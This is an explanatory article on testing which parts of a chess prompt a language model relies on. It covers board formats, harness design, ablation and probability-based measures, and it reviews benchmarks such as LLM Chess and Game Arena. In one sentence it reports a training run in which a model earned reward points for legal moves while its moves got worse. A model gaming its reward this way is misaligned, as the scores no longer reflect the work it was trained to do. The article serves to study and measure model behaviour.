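# Altering the board description to test what a chess-playing language model relies on

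## What the model is told about a chess position

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can play chess if someone writes the position down and asks for a move, and people have done this often enough to produce tournaments and rating lists. To find out which parts of the description the model relies on, researchers delete or alter part of it and check whether the move changes. What this test can show depends on what the original description contained, and two descriptions of the same position can differ a good deal in what they reveal.

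An ordinary program, called the harness, keeps track of the true position. On each turn, it writes a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts a move from the reply, checks that the move is legal and updates the board. The model receives only the new prompt unless the harness also includes the earlier conversation.

### One position, written four ways

The examples here all use one short game: 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6. The letters a to h stand for the files (columns) and the numbers 1 to 8 for the ranks (rows). A capital letter stands for a piece (N is the knight), and a square with no capital letter means a pawn move. White's queen on h5 and bishop on c4 both attack the pawn on f7, which only the black king defends. Black's last move attacked the queen but did not defend f7, so White plays Qxf7, which is checkmate. The king cannot take the queen because the bishop protects it, and the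 queen attacks e7, the only empty square next to the king.

Chess players know this as scholar's mate. The documentation of python-chess, a programming library that generates and checks moves, uses this game as a demonstration and shows the library confirming the mate. The position is useful for explanation because it is well known, but it is a poor test item because a model could produce Qxf7 from memory without using the description.

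The list of moves is one way to describe the position. Harnesses usually write it in PGN (Portable Game Notation), the common text format for whole games. Replaying the moves gives the board, the side to move and every earlier position, but a model that has only the list must work out where the pieces stand.

Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) describes the board directly in one line with six fields. The line for the running example is `r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4`.

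| Field | Here | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `r1bqkb1r/…/RNB1K1NR` | The ranks from the eighth down to the first, each read from the a-file to the h-file. Capitals are White's pieces, lower-case letters Black's, and digits count empty squares |
| Side to move | `w` | White |
| Castling rights | `KQkq` | Neither side has lost the right to castle on either wing |
| En passant square | `-` | None; a square appears here only just after a pawn has advanced two squares |
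| Half-move clock | `4` | Single moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move, for the fifty-move draw rule |
| Move number | `4` | The game is at its fourth move |

`4p2Q` means four empty squares, a black pawn on e5, two empty squares and the white queen on h5. The letter `w`, which means White is to move, matters as much as any piece, because if it were Black's move, the knight on f6 could take the queen.

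A FEN has no record of how the position arose. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, describe the conversion from history to FEN as many-to-one, and the running game shows why. Had White played the bishop first and the queen second, with the same black replies, the FEN would be identical down to both counters. For choosing a move this loss is nearly harmless. As Junkin and Nathanson point out, the best move in chess depends only on the present position, with one exception: a draw by repetition, which depends on whether the same position has come up before. (Here even the FEN settles the matter. A third occurrence needs at least eight half-moves without a capture or pawn move, and the clock stands at four.)

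FEN doesn't record the earlier positions needed to detect repetition, which matters in actual play. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) ran games between language models from FEN, and the games often ended in draws by fivefold repetition, so it added the last ten moves to the prompt. It also ran a "blindfold" mode, in which the model got the game history as a long conversation and no board.

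The third format is a diagram:

```
r . b q k b . r
p p p p . p p p
. . n . . n . .
. . . . p . . Q
. . B . P . . .
. . . . . . . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B . K . N R
```

This diagram contains only the information in the first field of the FEN. It is easier for people to read, since each file runs straight down the page. It omits the side to move, castling rights, the en passant square and the counters. The kings and rooks stand on their starting squares, but this doesn't establish castling rights, because a king that had moved and returned would look the same and could no longer castle.

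### What a legal-move list gives away

Some harnesses also list every legal move. White has 43 in the running example, and whether the list contains the answer depends on its notation.

Standard algebraic notation (SAN), used in the game score above, marks check with a plus sign and mate with a hash sign. Of the 43 entries, two end in a plus sign (Bxf7+ and Qxe5+) and one ends in a hash sign (Qxf7#). A model could pick out the mating move by its hash sign, without using the position of any piece. Coordinate notation, which chess engines use in their Universal Chess Interface (UCI), gives only the starting and ending squares. The mating move becomes h5f7, which has the same form as h5g5 or h2h3, so the model needs the position to have a reason to choose it.

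Deleting the check and mate signs from a SAN list removes most of the leaked information, but the letter x still marks captures. Only four of the 43 moves are captures, so a player who guessed among them would find the mate one time in four.

Benchmarks differ in how they supply the legal moves. *LLMCheesBench*, a package that scores models against a local engine, puts the FEN, a diagram and the legal moves in both notations into the same prompt. If its SAN entries carry the usual signs for check and mate, the prompt also reveals the solution to a position like this one. In *LLM Chess* (2025), by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, the model has to request a diagram or the legal moves, which are given in coordinate notation, and it makes its move with a separate action. ChessArena has conditions with and without the list, but Liu and colleagues gave it to the great majority of the models on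 their leaderboard because those models could not play effectively without it. A list in either notation also shows where White's pieces that can move stand, so it partly repeats the board.

### The Game Arena prompt

The best-documented prompt comes from Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which language models play one another at chess, poker and the social game Werewolf. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) prints the chess template in full. The template names the game as chess and then gives, in order, the FEN, the moves so far in PGN and the colour the model is playing. The central instruction is "Play your strongest move. The move MUST be legal." The model must reason step by step and end with "Final Answer" and a move in SAN.

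The model is not given a list of legal moves. If its move is illegal or malformed, the harness adds one line noting this, without a reason or a hint, and prompts the model again. The model gets up to three retries, and a fourth failure loses the game. In the running example, the harness would accept Qxf7 with or without the mate sign.

The designers supplied the move history as well as the FEN because some models, especially those available when the benchmark began, could not parse FEN reliably but handled a list of moves well. The history might also help a model adjust to a particular opponent, although it is almost irrelevant to the best move. The prompt asks for the strongest move because a model might otherwise assume the game is a friendly one. The step-by-step instruction tends to improve the moves and produces a written record that people can inspect.

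This is sensible for a tournament, but it makes it harder to tell what the move depended on, because the prompt contains the board twice.

The remark about FEN seems at odds with what Junkin and Nathanson found with models they trained for chess. Their model trained on move histories chose the engine's top move 40% of the time, against about 58% for a Llama language model they fine-tuned on FEN. They argue that a model given a move history must reconstruct the board before it can choose a move, while a model given a FEN can skip that step. The comparison is imperfect because one model was trained from scratch and the other started from a pretrained language model, the datasets differed, and each result comes from a single training run. A general-purpose model is also trained on different data, and may well have seen far more game scores than FEN strings.

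FEN is difficult for language models partly because of how they split text into chunks called tokens. An ordinary tokenizer may merge neighbouring letters such as `pk` into one token, so that a pawn and a king become a single symbol. Junkin and Nathanson could not get their pretrained models to learn from FEN until they split the string into single characters and wrote out the runs of empty squares.

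### Grading a move

Chess suits these experiments because a program can check with certainty whether a move is legal, and a chess engine can grade how good it is. The engine, usually Stockfish, searches ahead far beyond human ability.

Legality alone is informative because a model that has lost track of the board soon tries an illegal move. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often models had to retry after such moves. Google's Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings. One frequent error was a move that left the model's own king in check.

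For quality, engines score positions in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. A study page on Lichess, a free chess server, defines centipawn loss as the difference between the evaluation of the original position and that of the new one. With both evaluations taken from the mover's side:

loss = (evaluation before the move) − (evaluation after the move)

If the engine puts White 30 centipawns ahead before White's move and 120 behind after it, the move loses 150 centipawns. The running position shows a weakness of this measure. Engines report a forced mate as a number of moves, so whoever computes the loss must substitute a very large number, and one missed mate can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary positions in the average.

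Converting the evaluation into an expected win rate avoids this, because the scale stops at 100%. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call a move a mistake when it lowers the expected win rate by ten per cent or more compared with the engine's choice. In the running position, retreating the queen to f3 would easily count as a mistake, because it would turn a certain win into a roughly even game. Liu and colleagues also use win rates, but one of their measures credits any of the engine's top three moves, which here would include two that miss the mate.

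The strictest scheme requires an exact match. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. The model gets the FEN, without game history or a move list, and must submit one move in coordinate notation. Epoch generated the positions by program, so they appear in no other source, which avoids the memorization problem that scholar's mate has. The puzzles are hard. Of five human players who tried 20 each, the best two solved 75%, and one of those two had a US Chess Federation rating of 2400. Epoch reports that it can no longer establish which version of Stockfish it used to create the puzzles. This matters if the engine's evaluation is treated as ground truth, because the evaluation can change with the version and the time allowed for search.

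### How well general models play now

Much of the published work on altered prompts used models that played chess poorly. The most recent figures for playing strength come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public table based on games that language models play against one another and against engines of known strength. The prompts in those games contain the FEN, a diagram and the move history. The selection below is from 15 November 2026. A program that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400 on this scale.

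| Model (reasoning setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
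| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The first few entries have small samples, so their order could easily change. GPT-4 ranks below the random mover, probably because a second illegal move forfeits the game and the random mover never plays illegal moves. The most surprising result is that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model with no reasoning stage, outranks several much newer models.

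Ratings from different sources do not agree well. Bhaskar and colleagues (October 2026) had each model play 32 games and also placed the results on a Lichess scale. Their rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201, agrees with the table. Their rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2071, is nearly 500 points above the table's and far outside its interval, although both sources used the high reasoning setting. The two projects used different opponents, and neither played many games.

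*LLM Chess* uses its own rating scale. In December 2025, it rated o3 at low effort at 758. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 1511 on that scale, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark leaders. That is about 670 points below the model's rating in the Lichess table. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues also found that performance varied widely with the format of the prompt and the conversation, so a rating applies to a model and its harness together.

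Older findings about how well language models play chess should be cited with their dates. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that no model they tested could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates an amateur. The November 2026 table lists Maia-1100 at 1628, with twenty language-model entries above it.

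## What it means for a move to rely on a piece of information

A rating measures how well a model plays from a given prompt. It doesn't show which parts of the prompt the moves depend on, and people use "depend on" to mean several different things. Take the scholar's mate position, where Qxf7 works only because the bishop on c4 protects the queen. If a model plays Qxf7, someone might make any of these claims about the bishop:

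- The prompt contains the bishop's position (presence).
- A researcher could work out the bishop's position from the model's internal values (decodability).
- Changing the bishop's position in the prompt would change the move (reliance).
- The model could not play well without knowing where the bishop is (necessity).
- The bishop's position is enough by itself for the model to find the move (sufficiency).

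The claim of sufficiency is absurd for a single bishop but quite reasonable for a whole FEN. None of the other claims implies it.

### Present, decodable and used

It is easy to misjudge whether a model has been given a piece of information, because a prompt can imply a fact without stating it. For example, a move history determines where the bishop is, even without a FEN. The harness may also supply the information later. In the *LLM Chess* experiments that varied the board format, every illegal move triggered an error message containing the position in FEN, so a model that started with only a diagram also had the FEN after its first illegal move.

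To test decodability, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case of this in an image model they had trained to count objects. In the final layers, their probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects. Copying those internal values from a run on one image into a run on another had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same kind of patch, yet copying the values changed the answer. This was one model on a simple task, but it shows that decodability can mislead in both directions about what a model uses.

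In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a model on sequences of chess moves and could reliably read the board from its internal values. They point out that this "does not establish a causal link" to the model's output, and they ran separate experiments to look for one.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a direct way to study how information influences a model's behaviour, by removing the information from the model's internal values and measuring what changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides the procedure into four questions. Is the information there? Does the model do worse without it? Does removing it hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information? Does putting it back restore performance? All four questions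 also apply to a prompt, where they are much easier to answer because anyone can edit text.

### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

Intervening on something means setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter normally determine the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. This changes how the meat cooks but not the position of the gas knob.

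A chess harness has a similar structure:

```
FEN     = description of the true position
history = moves played so far
move    = model(instructions, FEN, history)
```

An experimenter intervenes on the FEN by replacing the first line with a string of their choice. The history and the instructions stay the same, so any difference in the move comes from the FEN or from randomness in the model. The experimenter could instead intervene on the position by choosing a different game and having the harness write both descriptions from it. This can show that the model responds to the position, but not which description it responds to, because both have changed.

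Comparing naturally occurring positions gives much weaker evidence than editing one piece of information in a single position. Suppose a model plays fewer illegal moves when the castling field reads `KQkq` than when it reads `-`. The field might help the model keep track of the game, but the two groups of positions also differ in number of pieces and length of history, and positions with full castling rights mostly come early, when the model may have memorized the moves. Editing only the castling field in one position keeps these other factors fixed.

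Medical researchers cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, so they randomise who receives the drug. In a chess experiment, the experimenter can run the same position with and without the edit, each time in a fresh conversation, and compare the two moves directly.

In a given prompt, a model's move relies on a piece of information if some change to that information alone changes the probabilities of the moves. The difference must exceed the noise floor, which is how much the probabilities vary between repeated runs of the unaltered prompt.

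The words "some change" and "in a given prompt" matter. Changing `KQkq` to `-` in the running example should not change the model's choice of Qxf7, since it is mate either way. That wouldn't show that the model ignores the castling field in a position where castling is the best move. A model might also ignore the FEN when the prompt includes the move history and depend on the FEN completely when it doesn't.

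Comparing whole games makes it hard to tell whether a particular move relied on a piece of information. *LLM Chess* compared prompt formats by playing 30 games per format against an opponent that moves at random. Once two games differ by a move, their positions differ too, and the difference in results includes the effects of everything that followed. The comparison fairly measures how much the format matters for winning games, but it can't identify which moves the format changed.

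Some experiments change the input during training instead. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compared FEN with PGN, and prompts with and without a list of legal moves, while training models by reinforcement learning. If a model trained without the list plays well, a model can learn to play without it, but one that has always had the list might still fail when it is removed.

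### Necessary and sufficient

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both terms for any model. Let S be one part of the input. The definitions compare four outputs:

- f(full): the output for the unaltered input
- f(S): the average output when S stays and random alternatives replace everything else
- f(rest): the average output when random alternatives replace S and everything else stays
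- f(none): the average output when random alternatives replace everything

For some small tolerance ε:

S is sufficient if the distance between f(full) and f(S) is at most ε

S is necessary if the distance between f(rest) and f(none) is at most ε

Both definitions depend on which alternatives are allowed. If the history can only be replaced with a blank, the FEN is sufficient when the model plays much the same moves from the FEN alone. If the history can be replaced with one from another game, the model must play much the same moves even when the history contradicts the FEN, which is a much harder test.

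The definition of necessity is also stricter than the everyday one. A part of the input is necessary only if removing it leaves the model's output about the same as it would be with no information about the input. The bishop on c4 would fail this test, because the other pieces still provide a lot of information. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a weaker test, under which a part is necessary if changing it alone can change the output. This test is close to the definition of reliance above, and the bishop could easily pass it.

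Other work defines the two terms as probabilities. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the probability of necessity as the share of cases with a given outcome in which the factor was present. Applied to prompts, this would be the share of Qxf7 answers that came from prompts with a FEN. This measure is poorly suited to a designed experiment because an experimenter could raise it just by including the FEN more often. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) counts the cases in which keeping only one part of the input preserves the output and removing that part changes it. If the FEN alone reproduces the original move in 90 of 100 positions, and deleting it changes the move in 15, then both conditions hold in at least 5 positions and at most 15.

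For playing strength, it is more practical to treat both as matters of degree:

cost of removal = quality(full prompt) − quality(prompt without S)

shortfall alone = quality(full prompt) − quality(instructions and S only)

A part of the prompt is more necessary the more performance drops when it is removed, and more sufficient the less performance drops when everything else is removed. The instructions have to stay in both cases, or the model won't know that it should produce a move. Liu and colleagues found that giving or withholding the move history changed their measures by only 1 to 5% in one of ChessArena's playing modes, so the history was hardly necessary there. This result doesn't show whether the history would have been sufficient, because a part can be sufficient without being necessary whenever the rest of the prompt can replace it.

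The distinction also applies inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes amnesic probing as a test of what happens when information is removed, and activation patching as a test of whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

### From token probabilities to move probabilities

The most sensitive measures need the probability of each move, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. A move such as h5f7 may take two or more tokens. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, scored moves by giving the model a FEN followed by "Best move in UCI:" and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate:

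score(move) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

If the model gives h5 a probability of 0.8, and then f7 a probability of 0.5, the move has probability 0.4 and its score is log 0.4. Doing this for every legal move and dividing each probability by their total gives a distribution over the legal moves:

P(move) = exp(score(move)) / sum of exp(score) over all legal moves

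How often a model ranks the correct move first depends partly on which candidate moves it scores. Parfenova first used a filtered list on 200 endgame puzzles, and Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move first in 24.5% of them. When the model scored every legal move on 50 of the puzzles, the figure was 16 to 18%. The smaller sample may explain part of the gap, but adding candidates can never raise a move's rank.

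Standard algebraic notation needs extra care because Qxf7 and Qxf7# are the same move, and their probabilities belong together. Coordinate notation avoids this.

Models that write out their reasoning before the move are harder to score, since the probability of the move depends on that reasoning. Some hosted models don't provide token probabilities. In both cases the experimenter can run each prompt many times and count how often each move appears, which is slower and less precise.

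### Flips and shifts

The simplest measure needs only the chosen moves:

flip rate = (positions where the chosen move differs) / (positions tested)

Parfenova shifted one king or pawn in 25 puzzles, keeping the position legal. The move the model wrote changed in 96% of the variants, and its most probable move changed in all of them. But Parfenova did not design the shifts to preserve the puzzle's solution, so a different move may have been correct in many of these variants.

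Flip rates also throw away information. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, give the example of an edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, which counts as a change if there are only two possible answers. An edit that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't count, although its effect is far larger. They use the total variation distance (TVD) instead:

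TVD(P, Q) = ½ × sum over all moves of |P(move) − Q(move)|

P and Q are the move probabilities before and after the edit. The result runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two distributions have no move in common. Siegel and colleagues prefer this measure to relative entropy, another common one, because it is symmetric and gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities. In chess, most legal moves have a very small probability.

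Here is an invented example. Someone deletes part of the prompt for the scholar's mate position, and the probabilities change like this:

| Move | Before | After | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf7 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qxe5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All other moves | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so the TVD is 0.30. (If any of the other moves became less likely, the true distance is larger, because grouping the moves hides the decrease.) Qxf7 is still the most probable move, so a model that always plays its top choice shows no flip, and an experiment that recorded only the top move would show no effect from deleting the text. But a model that samples from its probabilities now misses the mate 60% of the time instead of 30%. Often it will play Qxe5, which loses the queen to the knight on c6.

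An edit can also flip the top move while barely changing the probabilities. In another invented case, a model in the starting position gives e4 a probability of 0.46, d4 0.44, and all other moves a combined 0.10. After an edit, e4 has 0.44 and d4 has 0.46. The top move has flipped, but the TVD is only 0.02, and the model plays no worse because the two openings are about equally good. A hundred positions like this would produce a flip rate of 100% with no loss of strength.

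A large TVD doesn't imply weaker play either. If e4 had gone from 0.90 to 0.05 and d4 from 0.05 to 0.90, the TVD would be 0.85, but the model would still be choosing between two good moves. Its choice of move would rely on the edited information, even though it could play well without it.

The two measures often agree. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which uses both on language tasks, describes a model that assigned 99.8% probability to one answer. After a single adjective was added, it assigned 93.8% to a different answer.

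### Whether the moves are still legal

The legal-move rate is the share of positions in which the model's chosen move is legal. Legal-move probability mass, which Davis and colleagues introduced under that name, uses the probabilities instead:

legal-move mass = sum of P(output) over all outputs that are legal on the board

The probabilities must be the model's original ones, before any division by the total for legal moves, because after that division the mass is always 1. For the same reason, a TVD calculated over legal moves alone misses any shift towards illegal ones. Davis and colleagues apply the formula to the next token, which in their model is usually a single square. Their unaltered model put 99.7% of its probability on legal continuations.

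Legal-move mass can fall before the legal-move rate does. A model that puts a probability of 0.6 on one legal move and 0.4 on illegal ones has a perfect legal-move rate if it always plays its top choice, but its legal-move mass is only 0.6.

Whether a move is legal depends on the board, which becomes a problem when an edit makes the prompt disagree with the true position. Davis and colleagues graded the unaltered model's output against a board from which they had removed the piece used in its most likely move. The probability on legal moves fell to 41%, although the model had not changed, because that move had held about 60% of the probability and was now illegal. Any legality figure for the edited board needs this kind of baseline.

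The legality and quality of a model's moves can change independently. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) already scored whether a model predicted the move actually played separately from whether it predicted a legal one. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a language model on chess in several stages and tested each version on the same 100 positions. The legal-move rate rose from 38% to 61%, but the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice stayed at 9 or 10%, about what random legal moves would score on those positions. In an earlier attempt, the training reward added points for legality to points for quality, and the model learned to earn the legality points while its moves got worse.

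The chance level needs checking for each set of positions. In the scholar's mate position, a random legal move has a 1 in 43 chance of being the best one. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tested replies to check, where the player usually has few options, and a random legal reply matched the move actually played 29% of the time.

### Whether the moves are still good

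For quality, the natural measure is the change in centipawn loss. *VAM* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in chess, counts any negative loss as zero. (An engine sometimes likes a position slightly better once the move is on the board.) Mate counts as 1,000 centipawns, so retreating the queen to f3 in the running example would cost roughly 1,000. The effect of an edit is then an average over the same n positions:

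change in loss = (1/n) × sum of [loss(move after edit) − loss(move before edit)]

Both moves are evaluated on the true board. *VAM* also shows that the averaging can be done per move or per game. Averaging per game gives a short game full of blunders as much weight as a long, careful one. Using a fixed set of positions avoids this problem.

Researchers disagree about whether centipawns are the right unit. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) measures the drop in win probability instead, because losing 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a defeat in a level position but changes nothing in an overwhelmingly won one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) keeps centipawns because win probability barely moves once a game is decided, which hides the difference between a slightly inaccurate move and a serious blunder. Win probability is therefore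 better for studying results, and centipawns are better for studying how well the model still understands the position. If the two measures disagree about an edit, the difference probably comes from lopsided positions, which are worth examining individually.

Illegal moves have no evaluation, and leaving them out of the average can make a harmful edit appear to improve play. Suppose a model plays 100 legal moves with an average loss of 60 centipawns. After an edit, it plays only 40 legal moves, mostly in easy positions, with an average loss of 50. The average improves because it excludes the hard positions, where the model now plays illegal moves. A report should therefore give the legal-move rate alongside the average loss, or include a fixed penalty for each illegal move in the average.

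| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the move rely on this information at all? | TVD; flip rate if only the chosen moves are available |
| Does the information decide which move the model plays? | Flip rate |
| Can the model still follow the board without it? | Legal-move rate and legal-move mass |
| Is it necessary for good play? | Change in loss after removal, together with the legal-move rate |
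| Is it sufficient for the same move? | Flip rate between the full prompt and the reduced one |
| Is it sufficient for good play? | Change in loss between the full prompt and the reduced one, together with the legal-move rate |

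## Removing information from the prompt

Ablation removes one piece of information from the prompt to measure the effect of its absence, whereas substitution replaces it with different information. Chess notation makes it easy to substitute information by accident when trying to remove it.

FEN has no symbol for "unknown", so an attempt to remove information from the prompt can add a false statement instead. In the scholar's mate position, the castling field reads `KQkq`. Replacing it with `-` would falsely indicate that neither side may castle. Similarly, deleting the bishop on c4 would indicate that c4 is empty.

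### Ways to remove information

The cleanest deletions remove a whole line. *AutoHarness* (2026), a paper about having language models write harness code, prints a chess prompt with a diagram and a line headed "Valid moves", then deletes that line. Even this can cause problems. The paper's instructions for a model that plays directly require it to choose from the valid moves listed in the game information. If that sentence stays, the prompt refers to a missing list, and the model may be reacting to the confusion. The diagram also doesn't show castling rights or the en passant square, so deleting the list removes the only evidence about them.

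Masking keeps the label and replaces the content with a placeholder, such as `FEN: [not provided]`. This preserves the layout of the prompt, but the model also processes the placeholder. Kshirsagar had a similar problem when removing internal vectors from a chess model, which shortened the sequence. Filling the gap with padding tokens restored the length but worsened the model's score. The model had been trained to ignore padding, so making it attend to the padding introduced a new disturbance.

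A harness can also withhold information until the model requests it. All the information remains available, but a model that doesn't request it will move without it.

Finally, an experimenter can shorten the move history. If the prompt also contains a FEN, this removes only the record of how the position arose, but if the history is the only description of the board, even a small cut can make the best move impossible to determine. Suppose the prompt for the running example starts at move two, with 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6. White's first move must have been with the e-pawn, since the queen and bishop could not have come out otherwise, but Black's could have been e6 instead of e5. A pawn on e6 would block the bishop from protecting f7, so after Qxf7 the king could capture the queen. A model that still plays Qxf7 has probably filled in the missing moves from the many games that begin this way.

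All of these changes tend to produce more replies that the harness can't read, and those replies have to count as failures. Kshirsagar compared the moves from 100 positions under pairs of conditions, and an early version of the analysis dropped every position with an unreadable reply. It reported that one badly damaged condition matched the unaltered model's moves 87.5% of the time. The correct figure was 14%. (Fourteen matches among only 16 readable pairs would give exactly the wrong figure.)

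### What LLM Chess measured

*LLM Chess* probably contains the most extensive published experiments on removing information from the prompt for general-purpose models. These experiments cover two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both at low reasoning effort. Each model played 30 games per condition against an opponent that moved at random. The models played Black in every condition except one, in which they played White.

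In the default setup, each turn starts a new conversation that contains no board at all until the model requests the diagram, which is made of chess symbols, or the legal moves. The result is a score that counts a draw as half a win:

score = 100 × (wins + ½ × draws) / games

The scores are therefore not win rates, and a model that draws every game gets 50.

| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
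| Default: diagram and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Diagram always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Default, but with a diagram in plain letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Default, but with a FEN instead of a diagram | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN on request, no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Default plus the move history | 75.0 | 76.7 |
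| Both always in the prompt, plus the move history | 66.7 | 95.0 |

When Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues removed the option to request legal moves, they also replaced the diagram with a FEN to supply the castling and en passant rights, so the effect of the removal should be measured against the other FEN condition. Against that baseline, Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3 to 36.7 and o4-mini from 95.0 to 86.7. In their appendix, they describe these drops as almost 30% and almost 10%, but those figures are differences in points, of about 27 and 8. In relative terms, Grok 3 Mini's score fell by 42%.

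The main text of the same paper compares the condition with the default setup and reports that o4-mini improved by 10% without the legal moves. It suggests that some models may do better with their own reasoning. This seems to be a mistake, because the condition also replaced the diagram with the FEN. That switch added 21.7 points, and removing the legal moves then took away 8.3.

With 30 games per condition, o4-mini's drop in score is also too small to be sure of. It is two and a half game points, or about 8 points on the 100-point scale, and if the games are independent, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 7. Grok 3 Mini's drop is eight game points, or about 27 on the same scale, which is a little more than twice the largest possible standard error of about 12. That is reasonable evidence of an effect but a poor estimate of its size.

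With a score of 36.7, Grok 3 Mini lost eight more games than it won against an opponent moving at random. Such an opponent very rarely gives checkmate, so most of these losses were probably forfeits. The harness ends the game when the model fails three times in a row to give a valid action. Grok 3 Mini didn't forfeit any of its 52 games under the default setup. The drop in score may therefore have little to do with how well the model chooses between legal moves.

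The other rows show that presentation can matter as much as content. o4-mini scored 15 points higher when the diagram used letters instead of chess symbols, although both versions contain the same information. Removing the legal moves made a smaller difference. Putting the diagram and the legal moves directly into the prompt raised its score 23.4 points above the default, even though it could already request both at any time. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues attribute this to models' difficulty in choosing the right actions. An experiment that withholds information until the model requests it therefore measures both the effect of the information and the model's ability to request it.

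Adding the move history raised Grok 3 Mini's score by 13.3 points and o4-mini's by only 3.4. The effect on move quality was much clearer. *LLM Chess* counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. With the history, the blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5% of moves for Grok 3 Mini, and from 11.2% to 1.6% for o4-mini. The score barely reflects o4-mini's improvement, probably because an opponent that plays random moves seldom punishes a blunder. Many of the default games ended in a draw at the 100-move limit, so the score depends a lot on whether the model can turn a winning position into a win.

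Adding the history didn't help when the prompt already included the diagram and the legal moves. Both scores fell slightly, by one and a half game points for Grok 3 Mini and half a point for o4-mini. One possible explanation is that in the default setup, a model that moves without requesting the board has only the history to describe the position. That would explain the fall in blunders without implying that the history helps a model that already has the board, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

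### The position in the error message

The *LLM Chess* comparison between board formats holds only up to the first illegal move, because the error message after an illegal move contains the complete FEN whatever the format.

The extra FEN gives a model that misreads the diagram a second description of the board, while a model that reads the diagram correctly and plays a legal move never receives it. The leak therefore helps most in the positions where a bad format does the most damage, and it probably makes the formats look more alike than they are. o4-mini's scores still differed widely between formats. Grok 3 Mini's scores with the three formats were within two points of each other, and the paper concludes that the model is robust to changes in format. Because of the leak, those close scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear.

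The leak doesn't carry over to later moves, because each turn starts a new conversation. It also does less harm to the test that withholds the legal moves. The model could already request the FEN in that test, so the message mostly rules out one candidate move, and the baseline condition gets the same message.

Error messages that include the full position would ruin a stricter experiment in which the board is removed from the prompt entirely. The model could send any illegal move, receive the position in the error message, and play normally from there. Its score would then wrongly suggest that it doesn't need the board.

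One easy remedy is for the harness to report only that a move was illegal, as the Game Arena harness does. Another is to record the first attempt separately and measure the effect of the removal on that alone, which also avoids giving credit for a lucky third guess. Either way, it helps to read a few complete conversations, because an error message is easy to overlook when checking the prompt template.

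### What a legal-move list contributes

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues supplied legal moves because, without them, many models would have failed early and ended up with similar low scores. A list of legal moves contains information about the board and also narrows the answer down to a few dozen moves, so deleting it removes both the information and the restriction.

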